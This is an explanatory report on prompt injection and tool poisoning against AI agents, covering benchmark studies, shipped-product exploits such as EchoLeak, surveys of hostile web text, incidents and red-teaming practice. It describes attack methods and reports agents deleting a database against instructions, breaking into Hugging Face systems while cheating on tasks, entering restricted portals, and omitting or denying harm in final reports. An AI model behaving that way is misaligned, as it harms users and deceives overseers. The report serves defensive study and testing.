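*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures how often tool poisoning works, using more than 1,300 test cases built around 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. Each case adds one poisoned tool to a server's genuine tools and gives the model an ordinary user request. The attack succeeds if the model proposes a call that uses a genuine tool to do the harmful thing. A call to the poisoned tool itself counts as a failed attack, because it would be easier to spot.

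They tested 16 models, four of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 20 agent configurations. On average, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time, ranging from 5.1% against Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% against OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that altered one detail of a call the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email, worked 46.7% of the time. Attacks that made the agent call a different tool worked 26.7% or 36.7% of the time, depending on how the user's request triggered them.

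The models hardly ever refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at below 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually carried on with the user's request. Wang and colleagues think that safety training did little here because it teaches models to recognise harmful content, which these requests did not contain.

They also took injections from an older benchmark, InjecAgent, which places hostile text in tool output, and moved them into tool descriptions. With Qwen3-8b, these succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning on and never with it off, compared with 41.8% and 14% for their own poisoned descriptions. One likely reason is that tool output is the newest text in the context window when the model decides what to do next, whereas a description is one of many that have been there from the start. Other results fit this explanation fairly well. Li and Gao had more success with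 false error messages than with descriptions, and Zhang and colleagues measured a 39.2% success rate for false errors. But in Zhang and colleagues' study, instructions in retrieved documents, which are also recent text, did no better than instructions in descriptions. Whatever the reason, a model's score against injections in tool output is a poor predictor of its score against injections in tool descriptions.

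Wang and colleagues didn't execute the proposed calls, so their percentages don't show how often a file would have left the machine. The models they tested are from 2025 or earlier.

### Following the call to its destination

In a November 2026 study, Shaikh and Montaruli checked what happened after the model had decided. They also varied the framework to test whether the software between the protocol and the model offers any protection of its own.

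The researchers connected each agent to two MCP servers. The legitimate one offered five tools for handling files and making web requests, and the malicious one supplied the poisoned definitions. They planted a secret in a folder the agent could read, and set up a separate logging server to stand in for the attacker's computer and record every request it received. Then they gave the agent a harmless task. They ran 45 attack scenarios with 18 models in 12 frameworks, counting the OpenAI interface without a framework as one of the 12. This made 9,720 combinations, which they call cells.

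A cell counted as vulnerable if a request reached the logging server, or if the framework sent out a tool call that contained the server's address or the secret, or that opened the planted file. Of the cells that produced a verdict, 2,113 (22.9%) were vulnerable. The researchers checked 1,259 transcripts by hand, and a second full run gave the same verdict in 93.5% of cells. Each cell is close to a single attempt, so the rates do not measure how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

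The vulnerable cells fall into three tiers of evidence. In 255 of them (12.1%), the logging server received the secret. In 487 (23.0%), it received a request without the secret. In the other 1,371 (64.9%), the framework sent a harmful call but the server received nothing.

Most calls in this last tier could not have reached the logging server. In 1,067 cases, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and returned a dummy answer. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained, so these cases are more serious than the missing network traffic suggests. In another 290, the agent only opened the planted file, which is a much weaker result. Theft of the secret was confirmed in 2.8% of all cells with a verdict, about an eighth of the headline rate.

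Zhang and colleagues had already run real tools and inspected the results when Shaikh and Montaruli presented their work as the first to go beyond measuring whether a model complies. Shaikh and Montaruli's comparison of frameworks and independent network log are new.

### Large differences between models

Vulnerability depended far more on the model than on anything else. Claude Fable 5 was vulnerable in 0.4% of its cells, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 1.9% and GPT-5.5 in 12.4%. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 were each vulnerable in about 44%, and Amazon Nova Pro had the highest rate, 49.7%.

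In 2025, Wang et al. and Zhang et al. found that more capable models tended to be easier to poison, presumably because they were better at following instructions. That no longer holds in general. The three newest Claude models did much better than Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which were at 12.5% and 14.5%. Mistral's models got worse, from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that the effort each company puts into safety training matters most, but they could not test this.

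Recognising an attack did not always prevent it. Opus 4.8 refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Sonnet 5 was vulnerable in only ten cells, but in four of those it identified the prompt injection in its written answer and then made the harmful call. Someone who read only the first lines of those answers would have concluded that the defence had worked.

Some of the low rates may have little to do with resistance. DeepSeek-R1 was at 3.6%, although it had scored 70.9% in *MCPTox*. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed its task when no poisoned tool was present, so a model that often makes faulty tool calls would look safe in their data. DeepSeek-R1 could be such a model. The researchers also note that they based their scenarios on published techniques, so a model may have done well because it had seen similar attacks in training.

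### Differences between classes

Success rates also varied widely between scenarios. Parameter binding, which works through the values the model supplies to a tool, had the highest rate, and text hidden in invisible characters never succeeded.

| Class of attack | Cells with a verdict | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter binding | 208 | 51.9% |
| Instructions in descriptions | 5,359 | 27.2% |
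| Instructions in annotations (hints about a tool's behaviour) | 206 | 24.3% |
| Shadowing | 208 | 13.9% |
| Dynamic registration | 209 | 3.8% |
| Invisible characters | 209 | 0.0% |

A single scenario can produce at most 216 cells, one for each pairing of model and framework. Judging by the counts, every class in the table except instructions in descriptions uses only one scenario, so a different example might have given a very different figure. The figure for descriptions is more reliable because it covers 26 scenarios, but their results varied a good deal. Descriptions that switched to a language other than English succeeded 66% of the time, which suggests that safety training doesn't fully carry over between languages.

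The low rate for dynamic registration does not show that rug pulls are low-risk. The description in that scenario only claimed that tools were being registered during the session, and the researchers did not test actual registration. The shadowing scenario has a similar limitation. All the tests also used a single user request, whereas a real rug pull might come weeks after approval.

### Why the frameworks hardly differ

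Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time against nine of the twelve frameworks, because none of the nine checks a tool's description. Shaikh and Montaruli confirmed this in the source code, and the vendors they notified rejected all five of their reports. One of the nine is the plain OpenAI interface, at 25.3%, so agents built with the other eight were about as vulnerable as agents with no framework.

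A chi-squared test found no evidence that the differences among the nine frameworks were larger than chance would produce (p = 0.91). But the pooled rates conceal some variation. For a typical model, the best and worst frameworks were about ten percentage points apart, and for Llama 4 Maverick the gap was 36.5 points. With only 45 scenarios for each pairing of model and framework, chance could explain much of a ten-point gap but could hardly explain one of 36.5 points.

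Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, did better because it does not allow two tools with the same name. In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool, so registration failed and the model never received the poisoned description. Without the 250 cells this affected, Pydantic AI's rate is 25%, similar to the others.

AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, and none of its runs sent anything to the logging server. The models still generated the harmful calls, but AG2's tool executor rarely completed the ones that send data out. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing AG2 for safety because of this result, since a different configuration could allow the same calls to complete. The remaining framework, smolagents, had the highest rate, 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code, and the researchers think safety training based on ordinary tool definitions may not carry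 over to that format.

Five frameworks, four of them among the nine, normally fail or drop a definition when two tools share a name. To keep the tests running, Shaikh and Montaruli merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version. In ordinary use, some of these frameworks might also have blocked some of the 14 scenarios by accident, so the close agreement between the nine rates is partly due to the test set-up. This doesn't affect the finding that no framework inspects descriptions. The study also covers only 12 of roughly 50 frameworks that support MCP, with models as they stood in late July 2026.

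Huang and colleagues argue instead that, in finished applications, the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. They tried four attacks on each of seven clients. Five of the 28 attempts fully succeeded, four of them in Cursor. But Cursor was running a mixture of models, while most of the clients that did well were using Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Huang and colleagues themselves credit the model with the refusals to read private files. Claude Code offers some support for their view, because it only partially blocked the file-reading attack, while Claude Desktop blocked it completely with the same model. The two findings could both be true, since an application can add permissions and warnings that a framework lacks. Seven clients with different models are too few to settle how much the application contributes.

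### Can software spot a poisoned description?

Since the frameworks check nothing, Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner to see what a check would achieve. When a tool is registered, the scanner checks its description for encoded text, wording typical of instructions, and a length over 500 characters. They ran it on the 95 descriptions in their 45 scenarios and on 125 harmless ones from ten public MCP servers.

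The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios. Its check for instruction-like wording caught all 20, and its other two checks caught no others. Some of the scenarios that got through placed the hostile text outside the description, where the scanner did not look. Others used wording or characters that its patterns did not cover.

It also flagged nine of the harmless descriptions, or 7.2%. Six of these mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as telling the model which of two similar tools to use. Such mentions are normal in well-written descriptions, but they match the same patterns as shadowing. At that rate, someone with 50 tools connected could expect three or four false alarms before doing any work, and people who see that many warnings tend to dismiss them.

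These attacks came from a fixed list, and an attacker who can revise descriptions after testing them against a scanner would probably do better. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated this process for implicit poisoning, in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool. The attack's success rate reached 84.2% with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, and in the setting most favourable to the attacker, the detectors flagged only 0.3% of the poisoned tools.

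## What has happened outside the laboratory?

In the attacks on tool descriptions, researchers acted as both attacker and victim. Evidence from outside the laboratory comes in three grades. Researchers have attacked products already in use, which shows that an attack could work there. Companies and academics have found hostile text on live websites, which shows that somebody tried an attack. Only a real victim's loss, traced to an injected instruction, shows that an attack succeeded.

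Confirmed losses from prompt injection are very rare. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 incidents involving AI agents, all first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. It kept 199 after checking the sources and excluding cases not caused by an agent's own decision. Of these, 89 were attacks researchers had demonstrated on a shipped product, and 76 of the 89 were prompt injections. Another 72 incidents had caused harm in ordinary use, and only two of those were prompt injections.

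### Attacks on shipped products

The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation to draw on a user's email and their company's documents. An outsider only had to send one email containing instructions. When Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions led it to put private data from its context window into a web address.

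Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the email had to get past several safeguards, including a Microsoft classifier for detecting injected instructions and a filter that removed links. A weaker version of the attack required the user to click a link, but in the full version the browser sent the data automatically by loading an image. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

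Aim Labs, the research team that found the weakness, contacted Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished its fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The weakness received the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Customers had nothing to install, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously, as The Hacker News reported in *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but that term fits only the product, since the attackers were researchers.

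In the GitHub MCP case, also from 2025, an agent used an MCP server to work with code repositories, and the user's credentials gave it access to both public and private ones. As *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes, the hostile text was in an issue, a public report of a bug or request, and looked like ordinary maintenance work. When the user asked the agent to deal with the issue, the injected text led it to expose data from a private repository.

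Microsoft could fix EchoLeak on its own servers because the leak depended on how Copilot handled links and images. The GitHub case is harder to patch because anyone can post an issue in a public repository, the user had asked the agent to read the issue, and the agent had permission for the calls it made. A remedy would have to restrict which repositories an agent can reach in one session, or what it may do after reading a stranger's text.

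More recent demonstrations have targeted agents with wider powers. Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a controlled test in which one malicious calendar invitation made Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, give up a user's saved passwords. Check Point, which sells security products for AI systems, also attacked an OpenClaw agent through a series of ordinary chat messages that gradually filled the agent's long-term memory with notes it trusted. The agent then ran a harmful command it had refused before.

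Published attacks often stop working on newer models. Wang and colleagues took twelve injection exploits that had targeted shipped products, rebuilt them in an offline simulation, and ran them on five models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only 2 of 180 sessions ended in harm, although the injected text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs.

Some of these failures were due to the simulation. Several exploits depended on product details that the original reports left out, such as whether the interface automatically loads images in the agent's reply. The researchers restored such details where they could and reran eight exploits. Five of the eight then worked against GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, and between zero and four worked against each of the five newer models.

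No model completed the EchoLeak or GitHub attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the injected requests as attacks and refused them. All of these attacks were already public, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would handle new ones.

### Hostile text on the web

Google's security staff searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injections (*AI threats in the wild*, 2026). They used Gemini to judge whether each match was out of place on its page, then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the raw matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases.

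Much of the rest consisted of pranks, attempts to promote a business, requests for AI agents to stay away, and site owners' guidance on summarising their pages. One site tried to lure agents to a page of text that never finished loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, which it judged unsophisticated, and several to delete files, which it judged unlikely to succeed. It saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

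Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's post doesn't include the underlying counts, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands. Common Crawl's size varies from month to month, and Google doesn't say whether the figure allows for this. The archive also omits most social media and, because it holds only public pages, the private emails that an attack like EchoLeak would use. Google, which uses the post to promote its defences, expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication.

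In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 known phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The injections came from 285 hosts (roughly, websites), and site operators had placed 81% of them on their own sites.

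Results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections. Only 13 were attempts to extract secrets or a model's standing instructions. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt the model, mostly by telling it to produce junk. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by telling any AI to include a particular word in its reply.

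The researchers also tested how 13 models responded to such pages when asked to summarise them. Smaller models reading plain text complied most often, up to 8% of the time. When the page's structure was preserved, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Like Google's search, this study relied on known phrases, so it would have missed a carefully worded attack.

54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. The security company Forcepoint, which describes ten cases in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, also noticed shared templates and took them as a sign of organised tooling. But the same pattern would appear if site owners copied a popular snippet from one another. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

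Hidden text addressed to an AI often has a legitimate purpose. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that on GitHub such text is mainly used by repository owners to direct their own agents. It also cites a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés, so at least some applicants have tried the trick from David C's recruiter example. Ordinary businesses do something similar. Check Point reports that Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of "Summarize with AI" links that also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

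*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more alarming. It describes indirect prompt injection as "actively weaponized" and recommends the company's own products. Its twelve cases include a page written to make an agent send $5,000, a spa's attempt to get only positive reviews, a job candidate's attempt to get a high rating, and a blog with an instruction to print one word five million times.

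The most elaborate attack Unit 42 found was on a scam page advertising military glasses. The page contained 24 separate injection attempts designed to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an AI ad reviewer in actual use.

Unit 42 rates severity by what the injected text asks for, because it has little information about which attacks succeed. A single hidden line telling an agent to delete its database therefore counts as critical. Instructions to destroy data made up 14.2% of Unit 42's detections and instructions to make unauthorised transactions 6.2%, whether or not any agent followed them. The report does not give the total number of detections.

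### Payments without confirmed victims

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes a payment scam aimed at AI agents. The scammer set up a fake software documentation website with hidden text instructing visiting agents to buy a $3 licence key to resolve an error. Agents could also pay in cryptocurrency, at about 0.0012 ether.

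The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested in this attack. Zscaler suspects that the scammer had used the wallet in earlier attacks. Human visitors saw the same payment options as agents, so even a payment of the requested amount would not prove that an agent had made it.

Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool that had no spending limit and used no real money, and tested it with 26 models. Four of them paid, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler, which sells detection for such pages, says this demonstrates "measurable real-world impact", but the only agents known to have paid were in its own sandbox.

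It ran a similar test with a website impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told AI systems that the fake site was the official one. No model accepted this claim when it also had the real site for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 misjudged the fake site in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in another.

An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), states that the two campaigns caused financial losses. The entry is marked as AI-generated, and Zscaler's report documents no losses. A fake online running-shoe shop that Zscaler links to the payment scam is also among Unit 42's twelve cases, so adding the two companies' findings would count it twice.

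Check Point monitors prompts for attacks. Its detection rate for long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1%, while the rate for short ones stayed broadly stable. Because long prompts are more typical of agents that read outside content, Check Point considers the pattern consistent with indirect prompt injection becoming an operational threat.

The inference is reasonable but weak, because the detections are not confirmed attacks and some may be false alarms. Check Point's promotional page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, presents the same finding under the headline "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months", which goes well beyond what the company measured.

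### Confirmed harm

Wang and colleagues classify two of their 72 harmful incidents as prompt injections but do not say which two. One may be a cryptocurrency theft from 2026. According to a news report they cite, a trader used a tweet to Grok, xAI's chatbot, to trick an AI agent into sending tokens from a wallet. They may instead have counted the theft as manipulation, their term for persuading an agent in conversation.

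The figure of two could also be low because they classify incidents involving a malicious tool separately from prompt injection, and they may have put a case of tool poisoning there. But 62 of the 72 incidents had no attacker, so at most ten could be injections of any kind. This limit is approximate because language models assigned the labels. When another model relabelled the incidents, it agreed with the original label on whether there was an attacker for 66 of the 72.

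In the incidents without an attacker, the agent usually made a mistake or had too much authority. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database after the user had repeatedly told it not to make changes without permission.

Two prominent incidents from the second half of 2026 also had other causes. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Some of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. They coordinated on a message board that one of them had opened, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents influenced one another through text, but no outside attacker directed them.

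In September, the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals. Wang and colleagues built a simulation of this incident in which the browser had a saved sign-in. Five models used that sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, without any injected instruction.

Malicious code can also be confused with prompt injection. A package called postmark-mcp, discovered in 2025, posed as an MCP server for sending email and secretly copied users' outgoing messages to an outsider. The package's code did the copying after the agent made an ordinary call, so the attacker didn't need to manipulate the model. When Wang and colleagues simulated a mail server that added a hidden recipient, GPT-5.6-luna sent mail through it in all three sessions. The researchers acknowledge that such tests measure the malicious component more than the model.

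GlassWorm, a self-spreading program that Check Point describes, is also a case of malicious code. It hid in extensions for developers' software and copied itself into MCP packages across more than 150 code repositories. These attacks were possible because agents connect to outside tools, but even a model that resisted every injected instruction would have been exposed to them.

### Why successful attacks may go unseen

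The public record probably captures accidents better than thefts, because the owner of a deleted database soon notices, while someone whose assistant leaks a document still has it and may not notice. Among the 72 harmful incidents, 32 involved data loss and only 10 involved disclosure of data, a difference that may partly reflect how much easier it is for victims to notice data loss.

Agents also do not reliably report the harm they cause. Across the simulations that Wang and colleagues ran, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49. A user who relied on those messages could miss the damage even when no attacker had asked the agent to hide it.

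By the time someone notices an attack, the hostile text may be gone, and the incident can then look like an ordinary mistake by the agent. Providers have better records, but outsiders usually can't check them. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's assurance that attackers did not access sensitive user data through EchoLeak, but customers can't verify this themselves.

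On the other hand, companies that sell defences have good reason to publicise a confirmed victim. Unit 42 and Zscaler both searched live websites for attacks, and neither identified a victim. This makes it less likely that crude injections on public web pages are already causing widespread losses. It is much weaker evidence about targeted attacks through email or shared documents, which those searches did not cover.

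## How is the red-teaming of an agent organised?

Victims may not notice a successful attack, so developers can't rely on incident reports to learn where an agent is weak. They therefore use red-teaming, which is authorised testing in which people or programs play the attacker to find weaknesses. The online summary *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)* explains that the term comes from military war games, where a red team attacks a position that a blue team defends.

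### What the guides recommend

OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA, a nonprofit that promotes good practice in cloud and AI security) and the US standards agency NIST have published advice on red-teaming agents, but they divide the work differently.

In OWASP's guide to red-teaming generative AI (2025), testers evaluate the system layer by layer, starting with the model, then the implementation, then the complete system, and finally its behaviour at runtime, when people and other agents interact with it. A mail assistant whose model resists common injections might do well at the first layer but badly at the third, because its mail tool sends messages without anyone's approval. The guide also has a chapter on threat modelling, or working out who might attack, by what route and for what purpose. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, OWASP wants organisations to set the scope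 by risk, involve several teams and write reports that people can act on.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers only agents. It has four phases (preparation, execution, analysis and reporting) and 12 categories of threat, according to the reference page *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)*. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Offers Playbook for Red Teaming Agentic AI Systems* (2025) describes the guide's methods as practical and scenario-based. Testers follow an agent's whole chain of actions. The guide leaves threat modelling to a separate framework, so a team using it alone would need another method to decide which attacks its own users are likely to face.

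OWASP and the CSA are only partly independent sources. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists the CSA guide as a joint work, and its own advice starts with much the same steps of defining the objectives and scope, understanding the system and identifying the threats. OWASP also publishes a *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* with eight phases. The first is planning and scoping, according to the security vendor NeuralTrust.

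The advice from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is more about the attacks than the schedule. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests must keep changing because real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to the target. A company could complete every phase of the other guides with an old list of attacks and still learn little about how its agent would fare against a determined attacker.

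### From permission to retest

Suppose a company wants to test its mail assistant before release. It first gives the testers written permission. It may also need permission from other companies, because the assistant works through a mail provider and perhaps through MCP servers owned by someone else. The testers' written permission specifies the version of the agent, the accounts and tools they may use, the methods they may not use, and a person who can stop the test.

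A company with several agents also has to decide whether to test each one separately. Lambda, a cloud computing company, ran a competition called AgentBeats Security Arena with a group at UC Berkeley. In *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, Lambda analyses 1,433 winning attacks from the competition and reports that a meaningful share of them did not depend on the agent's job. An attack that works on a company's expense assistant is therefore worth trying on its mail assistant.

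The organiser then decides what the attacker controls and knows. The weakest realistic attacker here is a stranger who can send one email and never sees the result. A stronger one has bought the product and learned how its tools behave. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena assumed an even better-informed attacker, though it withheld the full tool definitions. Assuming a well-informed attacker saves testers the reconnaissance a real attacker would need to do.

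Where the hostile text goes also matters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test by Gray Swan, the security company that runs the Arena and tests models for their developers. Gray Swan put hostile text only in places that any outsider could reasonably reach and that could hold text of any length. An email's subject line, which was enough for one of the attacks on Google's assistant, would probably not meet the length requirement.

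The testers need a sandboxed copy of the assistant with an invented mailbox containing fake secrets, such as a password that exists nowhere else. If that password appears in a request to an outside address, it can only have come from the test, and no real person has lost anything. Shaikh and Montaruli used this method, with a planted secret and a logging server.

The sandbox needs testing too. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan attacks its own test environments, and has outsiders do the same, to see whether an agent could escape. The company also monitors what the agents do during a test.

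Tests with simulated tool outputs may give different results from tests with real ones. In the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to simulate some tool outputs, but they built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding agents. Attacks on the coding agents succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% for agents that used other tools. The researchers suspect that the real transcripts looked more like the material in the models' safety training. If they are right, a crude simulation makes an agent look more vulnerable to attack than it is.

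Before anyone attacks, the organiser writes down what counts as a successful attack. Two people looking for "misbehaviour" may score the same run differently, but a program can check the log to see whether the assistant marked the client's message as read. A human or a language model has to judge whether the final answer would have alerted the user. The organiser also has to measure how well the assistant does its normal work, because an assistant that refused to read any email would resist every injection in the mailbox but be useless.

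During the test, the testers plant a text, look at what the agent did, revise the text and try again. The organiser should record the number of attempts and the testers' skill, because a test that finds nothing means little without this information. In June 2026, Willison (2026) commented on a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. He thought that training had made such attacks much harder, but that these failures did not guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail.

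The testers then triage the results. They remove duplicates and rerun the successful attacks, since a model's output varies from run to run. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks from the Arena, some failed even on the model they had originally worked on. The testers also look for the cause of each success. If the assistant forwarded a private message, the model made a bad decision, but the framework may also have failed to ask for approval, or the assistant may have had a permission it never needed. Different people would have to fix each of these problems.

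The developer then receives a report with the transcripts, the agent's version and settings, the number of attempts, and the likely consequences for a user. After the developer makes changes, the testers repeat the attacks that worked. They also need to try some new ones, because the developer may have blocked only the wordings in the report.

### Who plays the attacker

A developer's own team has the best access: it can read the system prompt and the full logs, test versions that nobody outside has seen, and repeat a test after every change. But it may test for what it already expects. When Reflection's staff tried one fixed attack message on Beam, the company's new model, it worked in 3 to 4% of attempts. Gray Swan's automated attacker had up to 200 tries per scenario and found at least one working attack in most scenarios across a group of subjects that included prompt injection. The two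 tests also used different scenarios and different software around the model, so persistence may not explain the whole gap. Reflection states that its internal result does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

Outside contractors bring experience from testing other companies' models. Gray Swan runs private arenas for leading developers, where vetted testers sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their usual guardrails. This can expose weaknesses too dangerous to ask the public to look for. The drawback is that the client pays for the work and usually decides how much of it to publish. OWASP has issued criteria for choosing these contractors.

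Government institutes can compare rival companies' models. CAISI, for example, got DeepSeek's models to send phishing emails, run malware and leak login details, and found them more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models. The comparison would be more convincing if an institute outside the US repeated it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI also help to design competitions and analyse the results. The institutes mostly test the model in a simulated setting, so they may miss faults in the product that a company builds on it.

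In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each flaw they report. Bounty hunters typically attack the product as customers use it, including its permissions, filters and interface, so they can find leaks like EchoLeak that depend on how an application handles links and images. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws of any kind to nearly $172,000 and announced a joint security project with outside researchers. But nobody reports the attacks that failed, so a bounty programme can't give a success rate. It is also likely to draw people towards the flaws that pay best.

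Public competitions record failed attacks as well as successful ones, and they attract people companies would be unlikely to hire. The top performer in Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn. CAISI values competitions because people adapt their attacks to the target, as real attackers do. However, participants choose what to attack, so some models and scenarios get much more attention from skilled attackers than others.

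### Automated attackers

Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, consists of language models trained to attack other models with a range of strategies, including techniques that people used in the Arena. A program or a second language model grades each attempt.

To test Beam against prompt injection, Gray Swan collected 85 records of agents doing coding or personal tasks. Shade wrote a hostile text for a chosen point in each record, and Gray Swan replayed the run from that point with Beam in place of the original model. The attack succeeded if Beam carried out the assigned harmful action.

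Reflection reports two caveats. A model that takes over another model's half-finished task may behave oddly. Gray Swan had also trained this attacker against Claude models, so the attacker may be better at beating Claude than at beating Beam, which makes comparisons between models unreliable.

An automated attacker doesn't tire, and a developer can run it again on every new version, but it tends to repeat itself. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden with two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

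The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. Under the worst attack, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. These numbers are small, and the researchers had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. But the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups.

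According to the researchers, a tool that finds one successful trick keeps using it. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks compare wording, so superficial changes satisfy them. A developer that trains on thousands of rewordings fixes a few weaknesses and leaves others. The researchers built a system, PIPETTE, that sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attacker for finding a new technique. The number of successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a red team has been, and a vendor that advertises a large number should also say how many techniques the attacks use.

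General-purpose red-teaming tools may have been designed for chatbots, so they may not cover all the threats to an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) checks Microsoft's toolkit against the threats in the CSA's own guide and looks for gaps. A team that buys or downloads a tool would benefit from making the same comparison.

### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge

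The first of two large competitions in attacking agents ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan organised it, and UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, some of them not yet released. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

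The organisers wrote 44 scenarios and released them in four weekly waves. In each scenario, an agent had simulated tools and a policy, and participants tried to make it break that policy, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. Participants could message the agent directly (direct prompt injection) or, in many scenarios, plant text in its tools' output (indirect prompt injection). Some targets, such as getting a model to produce prohibited content, were closer to jailbreaking.

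In Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, participants had to write their attacks by hand and could be disqualified for trying to identify the anonymised models. AI judges gave instant verdicts, which participants could appeal to human experts at UK AISI. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, joined as a co-judge in the final week (Gray Swan, 2025).

Of the $171,800 in prizes, $86,000 went to people who beat the most combinations of model and scenario. A second success on the same combination earned nothing extra, so participants had a reason to try a working attack on other combinations. Another $45,000 was shared across all the successes, and $25,800 was reserved for the first person to beat a model on every scenario in a wave. Newcomers could earn $100 for a first success.

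The last $10,000 rewarded participants for finding harmless requests that a model wrongly refused. This prize is unusual and useful because it also helps expose models that resist attacks by refusing too much. The ten people with the most successes were eligible for fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI.

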